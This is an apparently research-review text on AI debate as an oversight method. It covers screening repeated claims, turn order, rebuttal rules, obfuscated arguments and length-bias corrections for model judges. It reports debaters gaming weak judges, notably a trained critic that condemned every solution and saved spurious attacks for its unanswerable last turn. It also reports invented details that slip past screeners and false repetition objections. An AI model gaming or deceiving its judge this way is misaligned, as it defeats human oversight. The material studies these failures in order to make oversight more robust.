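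| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

A judge who counts every report in full reaches 86% whatever the correlation, and a judge who sees only one report stays at 65%. When the correlation is 0.3, deleting the later reports puts the judge 9 points too low, and counting them all puts the judge 12 points too high. At 0.6, deletion is 4 points too low and full counting is 18 points too high. A screener that can only keep or delete a report will be wrong in both cases, but deleting causes the smaller error.

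When Shao and colleagues told the models exactly how the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B treated them as worth 5.5. An exclusion rule can therefore help most when the judge is a cheap model, as it often is in training, where it has to decide thousands of debates.

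### A screening procedure

Suppose the side that wrongly defends the file-deleting program makes three statements over three turns:

- "The program makes a copy before it deletes anything."
- "Users' files are always backed up first."
- "Tuesday's log shows the copy finishing three minutes before the deletion."

The backup statement is cumulative, but the log is new evidence, even if it comes from a test on a folder small enough for the copy to finish in time. A screener like O'Keefe's mediator could process the turns as follows.

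1. **Split each turn into claims.** Tools for this already exist. The study of AI persuasion that counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation had to separate them first.
2. **Match each claim to earlier claims by the same side.** Metales and colleagues built a matcher for whole news articles. Applying it to single claims in a debate is a proposal.
3. **Check whether the later version adds anything.** Metales and colleagues look for new names, numbers and quotations. Checking for new reasoning or a new answer to an objection is a proposal.
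4. **Delete, merge or flag the repeat.** The choice determines what the judge sees.

| Action | What the judge sees in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The opening statement and the log | Metales and colleagues tested deletion on news reports |
| Merge | One statement: the program copies before deleting, as Tuesday's log shows | Proposal |
| Flag | All three statements, with a note that the second repeats the first | Metales and colleagues tested similar notes on news reports |

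None of these experiments tested exclusion in an AI debate. No opponent answered the news reports, and the debate experiments by Khan, Michael, Kenton and their colleagues limited the number of words but did not remove repeated points. The error rates below come from news reports and may be quite different for arguments.

### How often matching fails

Metales and colleagues first compared wording by splitting each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linking two articles if they shared a large enough proportion of them. This method caught 92% of reprints with light edits, such as a missing first line. But when three language models each paraphrased 200 articles, it caught none of the 600 paraphrases.

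The program then treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations were new.

| Later article | Share the program treated as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by a language model | 81% to 91%, depending on the model |
| Rewrite with invented details added | 74% |
| Journalist's article based on the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

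The program rarely removed real corroboration, but it missed most articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. People don't always agree on these cases either. When two of the researchers separately labelled 250 pairs of articles as independent, from the same source, about different events or unclear, they disagreed on 25.

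Even so, the screening had a large effect on verdicts. With both methods in use, phi4 accepted 9% of the lies that spread through copies and 14% of those that spread through rewrites, compared with 57% to 67% without screening. Its acceptance of truths fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 accepted 7% and 9% of the lies, down from 56% to 62%, but its acceptance of truths fell by 10 points.

These gains depend on who does the copying. In the simulation that introduced this method, each copied lie had ten copies, while most true reports had none. Screening therefore removed much more support from lies than from true reports, even though the judges had little other way to tell them apart. In a debate where the honest side repeats itself just as often, screening would not favour the truth in this way.

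Training would probably make debaters better at evading the screener. Rewording already defeats simple text matching, and a test for new names and numbers gives a debater a reason to invent some. When the rewrites included invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the lies after screening. Under such a rule, a debater might embellish a true claim instead of repeating it, which would be worse for the judge.

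### What a screener may wrongly remove

Names and numbers are a poor guide to whether a claim is new. Metales and colleagues point out that an article in which a minister confirms something contains the same names as one in which the minister denies it. This happens constantly in debates, because a rebuttal has to mention the claim it rebuts. Comparing each claim only with earlier claims by the same side would help, but the screener could still delete a debater's correction of its own mistake.

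Their program also treats a later text with no names, numbers or quotations as a copy. Such texts are presumably rare in news, but a critic in a debate might use its second turn to explain why a step in the proposer's argument doesn't follow, without naming anything new. The program would then delete the most useful part of the exchange.

Debaters sometimes need to repeat a point. If the critic says that line 212 deletes the folder too early and the proposer responds by praising the error messages, the critic should be able to raise line 212 again. This shows the judge that the proposer had a chance to answer and didn't. A screener that compares claims one at a time would miss this. The screener should keep a restatement when the opponent hasn't answered the original, and shorten it if necessary. But a debater could claim that every answer was inadequate, so the screener would have to judge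 the quality of the answers as well as whether each claim is new.

A strict rule can also discard corroboration. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source, then scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability. When the later reports were copies, the instruction cut Claude Haiku 5.5's average error from 0.031 to 0.001. When reports from the same source were independent, it raised the error from 0.014 to 0.043. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error on the independent reports without the instruction, but it raised their error to 0.044 because they followed it exactly. A screener would lose evidence in the same way if it kept only one of three separate measurements because they all came from the same laboratory.

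Finally, the screener may be biased. If it recognises repetition more easily in plain prose than in technical prose, it will remove more from the side that writes plainly. Such one-sided removal can reverse a verdict, and the judge cannot correct the mistake because it never sees what the screener deleted. A developer could check for this bias by giving both sides the same number of repeated points and comparing how many the screener removes from each.

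### Letting the opponent object

Lawyers usually object to the other side's evidence themselves instead of waiting for the court to notice a problem. AI debaters could do the same by quoting both versions of a point their opponent has repeated and asking for a ruling. They have a reason to look for repetition and to ignore harmless cases. The objection is easy to check, since even a judge who knows nothing about the subject can compare two sentences. This method suits AI debate, which relies on each side to expose the other's faults, and it avoids having a separate model decide in secret what the judge may read.

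The drawback of objecting to repetition is that the judge has already read it. Ye and colleagues found no reliable evidence that warning people that some statements may be false reduces the illusory truth effect. Cues that marked a particular statement as false reversed the effect on average, so people rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one. But an objection to repetition only tells the judge that a statement isn't new, not that it's false. The objection also has to mention the statement, which repeats it.

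Models differ in how they respond to such notes. Metales and colleagues told their judges that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. With three copies, the note hardly changed how often Llama 3.2 (71% to 74%) and phi4 (90% to 82%) accepted false claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero. That was too large a drop, since Gemini accepted 64% of the same claims after a single report with no note. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false, rather than as a reason to count it once.

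A dishonest debater could exploit this by objecting to good evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the false claims when Metales and colleagues gave it three differently worded reports, but only 36% when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. The model could not check the note. In a debate, falsely objecting that three independent witnesses are repeating one story could make the judge discount them.

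The wording of the note may help. Shao and colleagues tested one explaining that copies add nothing, that different reports from the same source may still add something, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four main models they tested, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 with copies much less than the strict rule did. A strong judge could therefore receive the full debate with such a note, while a weak one might need the screener to delete the repeats.

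The two methods could also work together. The opponent would object to passages as repeats, and the screener would check only those passages before the judge read the turn. The screener would then have fewer chances to delete something useful, and the judge would see neither the repeats nor any false objections. To discourage frivolous objections, the developer could deduct words from the opponent's budget whenever the screener rejected one. This arrangement is a proposal, and it would still fail if the screener couldn't tell repetition from corroboration.

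## The order of turns and the limits on rebuttal

Adding turns lengthens a debate, just as raising the word limit does. If each side writes 150 words per turn, the judge reads 300 words after one round and 900 after three. The extra rounds let each side answer the other, but nobody can answer the last turn, so the debater that speaks last has a reason to save its most doubtful claims for the end.

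Suppose the file-deleting program is actually safe, but its critic ends the debate with "Line 340 deletes the backup as well." The proposer could show in one sentence that line 340 only writes to a log, but the debate is over. The claim would pass a word budget because it is short, and a screener because it is new. The critic has a last-mover advantage, the gain from speaking when no one can reply.

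### Sequential, simultaneous and three-turn debates

In a sequential debate, each side reads everything written so far before its turn. Adding a turn only shifts the advantage of having the last word to the other side. The table assumes 150 words per turn.

| Format | Order | Proposer's words | Critic's words | Whose last turn goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns | Proposer, critic | 150 | 150 | Critic's |
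| Three turns | Proposer, critic, proposer | 300 | 150 | Proposer's |
| Four turns | Proposer, critic, proposer, critic | 300 | 300 | Critic's |
| Two simultaneous rounds | Both, then both again | 300 | 300 | Both |

The three-turn format gives the proposer twice as many words as the critic, even though every turn has the same limit. A developer who wants equal totals has to halve the word limit for the proposer's turns or double it for the critic's.

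In a simultaneous round, neither side sees what the other is writing until both have finished. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used two such rounds, after the proposer had given its answer and the critic had agreed or disagreed with it. This format prevents either side from tailoring its closing turn to the other's closing turn. But each side must wait until the next round to reply, and either can still make a new claim in the final round that the other cannot answer. The judge also has to read one of the two closing turns last.

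### A critic that saved its attack for last

Training makes the last turn riskier, because over thousands of debates a debater can learn which bad arguments succeed there. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which this happened. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Some debates ended after one critique. Others had four turns: a solution, a critique, a reply from the proposer and a closing turn for the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

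Proposals became more accurate in every run. With Llama as the judge, both kinds of debate produced better proposals than training without a critic did, but worse ones than training on the correct answers did. In the four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then to insist in its closing turn that the solution was wrong. When a copy of Qwen3-30B judged instead of Llama, the critic still became harsher, but the verdicts got worse more slowly.

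The proposals kept improving even though the judge was rejecting correct ones, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive more reward than the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions receive no reward, but on average they receive more than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to do better mathematics. It would stop learning if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected both kinds equally often.

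Wells and colleagues blame the protocol, which gives the critic no incentive to be honest when the solution is correct and always gives it the last word. They suggest a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. They also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Neither repair is complete. The proposer can't point out a spurious attack made after its last turn, so the penalty would need an additional turn or a later check. If a weak judge decides whether the attack was spurious, the critic may be able to fool it about that too. Simultaneous closing statements prevent the critic from reading the proposer's closing first, but it can still hold back its attack until then. The researchers don't know whether such patches will produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures will keep replacing the ones they fix. They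 ran each set-up with only one random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic, so the gains from debate are less certain than the critic's bad behaviour.

Giving the critic the last word doesn't by itself make the judge unreliable. The critic also spoke last in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer. They note that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems before training, while their own model had much more to learn. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so it may gain more from inventing them. Their critic could also write only 150 words before being penalized, while the other study allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words.

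### Barring new arguments from rebuttals

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes how American policy debate restricts what speakers may do with the last word. Two teams each give two constructive speeches to set out their arguments, and then two rebuttals, where they may only continue arguments that someone has already made. The affirmative team, which has to prove the proposition, speaks first and last. If its final speech contains a new argument, the judges know to ignore it.

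The format reverses the speaking order when the rebuttals begin so that the affirmative speaks last. The negative team gives its second constructive and its first rebuttal back to back, with only a few minutes of questions in between. In school debates, these speeches last eight and five minutes, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer both. At 300 words a minute, the negative can speak up to 3,900 words and the affirmative can answer with up to 1,500. Each team has 26 minutes in total, so a format can give both sides equal time overall and still leave one badly short of time at a particular point.

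Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater and one of the researchers behind *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, proposed a version for AI in a comment on the post. Each side should present its full case in its first speech. After that, an argument is admissible only if it responds directly to a new development. A critic may not wait until the last speech to attack a step it could have attacked earlier. Developers would prompt or train the judge to enforce these rules.

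In the example of the file-deleting program, the critic could not approve the program in its first turn and then attack line 212 in its last, because line 212 was there from the beginning. But if the proposer's rebuttal introduced Tuesday's log, the critic could reply that the test folder was unusually small. This rule is close to the one courts use for reply briefs and is just as hard to apply.

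The rule can also exclude true points. A critic may honestly overlook line 212 at first and notice it only while answering the proposer's rebuttal. If the judge ignores this late point to keep the debate fair, it approves a dangerous program. Admitting the point and giving the proposer another turn would be safer, but would make the debate longer.

Elasky also mentions a theoretical drawback, which he credits to Beth Barnes, who worked on AI debate at OpenAI. If each side has to write out its full case at the start, debate can settle only problems in the complexity class MA. These are problems for which a fast judge, who may flip coins to decide what to check, can verify a single written proof. The branch-by-branch debates that Irving and colleagues proposed can reach PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. For that kind of debate, Elasky tentatively suggests instead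 that each new argument must contest the point the debate has reached and may not go back to an earlier one.

Some former debaters doubt that human formats offer many remedies. David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, said that they show more about how debate fails than about how it could succeed. Competitors misuse buzzwords, for example, because judges reward it. He added that extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike, which makes a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself. Training a model to argue aggressively might also give it bad habits elsewhere. Elasky largely agrees. He says that in policy debate and the related Lincoln-Douglas format, competitive pressure has removed almost everything except the two sides, the speech times and the announced topic, and that teams often don't debate the topic.

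The post's author replied that researchers should at least test a structured format against a simple one. The objection is persuasive against copying policy debate as a whole but weaker against the ban on new arguments, because Wells and colleagues' critic did what the ban is meant to prevent, and Elasky recommends a form of the ban despite his doubts about the rest.

### Paying for another round

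A protocol doesn't need a fixed number of turns. The 2020 proposal that lets a debater give up reward for another round came from Barnes and Paul Christiano, who called the arrangement recursion payments. Suppose a win is worth 1 and another round costs c. A debater that cares only about its expected reward should pay when

p(win after another round) − p(win now) > c.

The false claim about line 340 might, for example, cut the proposer's chance of winning from 80% to 30%, and a reply might restore it to 80%. If each extra round carries a penalty of 0.1, the proposer gains 0.5 by replying and loses 0.1, so the bluff lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.5. As long as a good reply repairs the damage, the advantage of speaking last is no larger than the penalty for replying. Debates also stay short when neither side has anything useful to add, whereas a fixed limit requires a developer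 to choose one length for both easy and hard disputes.

If the judge finds the bluff as convincing as the reply, the proposer has nothing to gain from paying. The debaters also have to know how likely they are to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. The average rose from 73% after the opening speech to 83% after the closing speech. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57%.

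A proposer that wrongly believes it is winning won't give up reward to answer a damaging claim. The models tested were from early 2025 and had not been trained on the outcomes of their debates. Losing reward might teach a debater to estimate its chances better, but the debater would also have to learn which claims the judge believed, and that could help it mislead the judge in later debates.

### Whether a rebuttal helps

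Experiments disagree about whether extra turns improve the result.

| Study | Did verdicts train the debaters? | Judge | Task | Effect of extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No | Weaker models than the debaters | Programming, grid puzzles | None measurable |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Yes | Small model that reasons | Competition mathematics | None in preliminary runs |
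| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Yes | Same model without private reasoning | Competition mathematics | Better verdicts and proposals |
| Arcadia Alignment | No, but selection imitated training | Model giving one-word verdicts | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs | Better on programming and puzzles, worse on proofs |
| Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MADRAG* | No | Apparently GPT-4o-mini | Scoring school essays | Much worse |

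*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, has the clearest evidence that rebuttals are unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates in which the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same with and without rebuttals. The critic's opening had already given the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

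Rebuttals may have led the other two judges to check answers for themselves more often. Among correct verdicts in the sample transcripts the researchers reviewed, adding rebuttals raised the share in which the judge had done this from 16% to 31% for one judge and from 25% to 53% for the other. Verdicts didn't improve overall, though, because in these pairings the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer.

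Kenton and colleagues found a clear benefit from a third turn with the weakened judge. Its verdicts stayed closest to the truth in three-turn debates, then in two-turn debates, and were least reliable without a critic. Proposers trained with three turns and the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as those trained with two turns and the standard judge. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no gain from a third turn, probably because two turns already kept that judge reliable.

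The rebuttals were not carefully argued. The proposer used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, and the critic kept bluffing even though the proposer could now reply. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematical details. An emphatic denial may be enough to make a weak judge re-examine a claim it would otherwise have accepted.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 50,000 texts in all. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct after reading the exchange. The researchers didn't train the proposer. They calculated which solution it would submit if it drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked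 best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, with no ties, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being submitted, compared with 2% if the proposer submits one at random. As n grows, the proposer's choice depends more on the judge's preferences, as it would in training.

On ten programming questions, selection without a critic made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately, a sign that it was exploiting the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on grid puzzles. Giving the proposer extra private thinking, as long as the longest critique and rebuttal, didn't produce the same gains on these two tasks, so the extra text alone can't explain them.

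On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often. The judge couldn't run the checker and had to answer "yes" or "no" without working through the proof, so a confident defence of a broken proof may have been hard to resist. All these results come from small sets of questions, 28 in the main experiments. Selecting the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals brought only small, statistically insignificant gains on the programming questions.

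This last result conflicts with the DeepMind experiments. Kenton and colleagues report that debates with a fixed critic did about as badly as having no critic, or worse, and conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Selection only chooses among texts a model already writes and can't develop new habits as training can, so Arcadia Alignment may not have put enough pressure on the proposer for a trained critic to matter. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes list and withdraw several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted it.

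Keramati and colleagues found the largest harm from a second round. Their system scores school essays on qualities such as ideas and organisation. An advocate describes the essay's strengths, a sceptic describes its weaknesses, and a judge gives a score. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When the judge saw both sides' arguments, a second round lowered agreement on the score for ideas from 0.48 to 0.14 for one set of essays and from 0.57 to 0.17 for the other. Agreement on every other quality fell too.

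The researchers suggest that longer debates became wordy, drifted away from the essay and contradicted themselves. They ran each version only once, and the baseline scores match those they report for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The task also differs from the others. Each speaker had to describe only strengths or only weaknesses, so a second round may have produced more extreme praise and criticism of an average essay. Speakers can use a reply to expose a false claim about a program, but a dispute over whether an essay deserves three points or four may involve no false claims.

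The judge's ability to check claims explains much of the disagreement. A judge needs a rebuttal only when it can't test the critic's objection itself, because it may then believe a bluff that nobody contradicts. Training makes bluffs more common, so inference-only experiments probably understate the value of a rebuttal. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the results with a critique and rebuttal hardly changed when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason step by step on the programming questions.

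### Who speaks first

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people favoured the side that spoke first in each round, even though the second speaker had the last word in every debate. They chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it accused the culprit and 59% of the time when it accused someone else. They therefore identified the culprit only 41% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke second. The second speaker's rebuttal could not include new evidence, which may have made the last word less valuable.

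The speaking order may not explain the whole gap. There were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If the two in which the accuser spoke first were easier, people would have done better on them in either order. The researchers also chose as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story found most suspicious, so some stories may have been misleading enough to push accuracy below 50% even if the order had no effect. To separate the effect of the order from that of the story, they would need to run each story in both orders.

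In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, a jury of six model judges chose the opposition, the side listed second, in 43 of 60 debates (71.7%). Chance is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, and the researchers call it unexplained. The speeches in each round were simultaneous, so the opposition didn't gain by reading its opponent's current speech. The judges' instructions list the opposition's speech after the proposition's in every round, which suggests that the judges read it last. The topics may also have favored the opposition. Most required the proposition to defend a detailed new policy, such as a cap on voting rights in social media companies, and finding fault with such a policy may be easier than defending it.

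The debaters' instructions warned that a response in the final speech to an early argument would count for less, but the judges' instructions did not. The 71.7% therefore doesn't show that model judges ignore such a rule. The jury was also unreliable in general, with unanimous verdicts in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the researchers did not base their main findings on it.

When speeches are simultaneous, a developer can test for an order effect without running a new debate. Neither side's speech refers to the other's from the same round, so the developer can show the judge the same debate with the opposition first. If the opposition still wins about 70% of the time, its place on the page doesn't explain its win rate. In a sequential debate, swapping the text would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the developer would have to run a new debate with the roles reversed.

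### Arguments that no fixed number of turns can settle

Extra turns help the honest side only if it can find the mistake in its opponent's case. It can't do so against an obfuscated argument, which is a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can locate.

To locate the mistake in the debate about prime numbers, Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong at each of the thirty or so splits. Suppose he has good reason to doubt the total but can't count the primes in either half, and only one half is wrong at each split. He has to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly thirty times in a row is about one in a billion. After one wrong guess, the rest of the debate concerns correct counts, and Bob seems to have lost fairly.

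More turns would barely help Bob. If Alice presents 100 separate steps with one hidden mistake, and Bob can challenge one step per turn, he has a 3% chance of finding the mistake in three turns and a 10% chance in ten. Alice can make her argument longer however many turns there are.

The judge can't solve the problem by deciding how to treat unrefuted arguments. If it accepts every argument in which Bob fails to find a mistake, Alice can win with obfuscated ones. If it believes Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, Bob can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

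*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to address this problem. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

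With the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover has to pick out a step whose probability is wrong, but it doesn't know where the mistake is either. Not knowing now puts the prover at a disadvantage, whereas in an ordinary debate it put only Bob at a disadvantage.

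The same estimates would cast doubt on a sound argument, because a prover would struggle to show that a step deserves 100% rather than 99%. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions stay nearly the same when the estimates change slightly. For example, a claim that rests on several independent lines of evidence can still be well supported when each is slightly doubtful, but a claim that needs all 100 steps to be correct can't. An honest prover has to find a stable argument for its claim, and some true claims may not have one.

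## Correcting for length at the judge's end

Word budgets, exclusion rules and fixed turns restrict the debaters, and any of them can keep a true point from the judge. A developer could instead leave the text alone and correct the judgment by adjusting the score afterwards, instructing the judge better, or editing the judge's internal workings. Researchers developed most of these corrections for judges that compare single answers, so it is less certain how well they would work on debates.

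### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction adjusts scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that a developer could raise the win rate just by asking the model for longer answers. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

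Their remedy estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It uses a logistic regression, which turns a sum of influences into a probability:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ],

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The sum has three terms:

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the model m and the baseline b.
- φ tanh(Δ/s) is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh curve flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less.
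- (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ allows for the instruction x. γₓ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty changes the model's chances.

To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and they average the rest over all the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

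For example, a hypothetical model might have a quality term of −0.5, an instruction term of 0.1 and φ = 1.2, and give an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length contributes 1.2 × 0.76, or about 0.91. The three terms add up to 0.51, which gives the model a 63% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

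With the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chance could still explain this improvement (p = 0.07), and the voters may have a length bias of their own.

The correction lets developers inflate a model's score in a new way, by cutting its answers to a few characters wherever it did badly and leaving its best answers whole. The judge rejects the shortened answers, but the regression attributes those losses to length, so the estimated win rate at equal length rises sharply. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected score was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. They then penalised large values of φ, so that the regression attributes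 losses to the model's quality first. That reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one. The same trick raised the score by about 41 points under a simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones.

A deeper problem is that the regression estimates φ by comparing the instructions on which a model wrote more than the baseline with those on which it wrote less. This isolates the effect of length only if the extra words are unrelated to the quality of the answer, but models often write more when they have more to say. The regression then counts part of the value of the content as an effect of length and subtracts it. In the dispute over the file-deleting program, the honest debater needs another sentence or two to explain that the copy runs in the background. If the explanation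 convinces the judge, a correction like this would remove some of the credit for it.

### Matching the lengths

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a 350-word answer, for example, with the reference answer in the 200-to-400 band.

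They also asked people to compare answers with AlpacaEval's ordinary references and with the matched ones. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers under three prompts.

| Prompt asked for | People, ordinary references | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detail | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
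| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People clearly preferred the answers in the bottom row to the ordinary references, but length control scored the two as equal. It also scored the brief answers 24 points higher than people did. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable because length also affects what people prefer.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to length control, which estimates the result at equal length, because the people in the first column compared answers of unequal length. It is fairer to compare the length-controlled scores with people's verdicts on the matched answers. The scores are then off by about 6, 2 and 10 points, instead of 24, 7 and 17. The largest remaining error is still that they undervalue the most complete answers.

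The judge's scores on matched answers were within about a point of people's. But people's preference for the answers in the bottom row fell by 8 points when the references were similar in length. If the extra detail was useful, matching removed credit that those answers deserved. A benchmark can't settle whether it was useful, because that depends on whether the reader wanted the detail.

Matching also assumes that GPT-4 can write an equally good answer at any length. If a question needs only fifty words, a reference answer of 800 to 1,000 words has to be padded, so a padded answer of that length is compared with a weak reference. The length bands are also wide, so a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one.

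AdapAlpaca is more convincing as a check on whether a model has really improved. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on preferences between answers, made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models 39% to 45% longer. Their win rates rose by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the ordinary references but by only 3.2 to 7.0 points against the length-matched ones. Matching for length therefore removed between a sixth and a third of each model's apparent gain.

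In a debate, matching would mean holding one side to the length of the other, which is close to a symmetric word budget.

### Prompts, rubrics and worked examples

A developer can also give the judge better instructions. Soumik compared nine strategies on 400 pairs of answers with human verdicts. In the most elaborate low-cost strategy, the judge reasons step by step, scores both answers from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.

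Claude Sonnet 4 gained most from this combination. Its agreement with people rose by 11.2 points in the first version of the paper (April 2026) and by 11.5 points, from 58.0% to 69.5%, in the later version. In the later version, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 4.5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

A smaller length bias doesn't explain these gains. The next table gives scores from the later version's padding test, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer.

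| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer under the combined strategy, and Soumik found no strategy that reduced this preference in every model. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since it could come from the 16 reversed pairs, where the longer text may have been better. The scoring criteria may also contribute, because two of the five are completeness and depth of reasoning, and an answer with more in it will tend to do well on both. But the criteria can't be the whole cause, because step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect without them.

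On a second set of about 200 pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.5%. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so declaring a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagree discards correct verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and lowered no model's. A debate between a right answer and a wrong one resembles this second set more than the first. This suggests that a debate judge should reason step by step but not have to declare a tie when its verdicts conflict.

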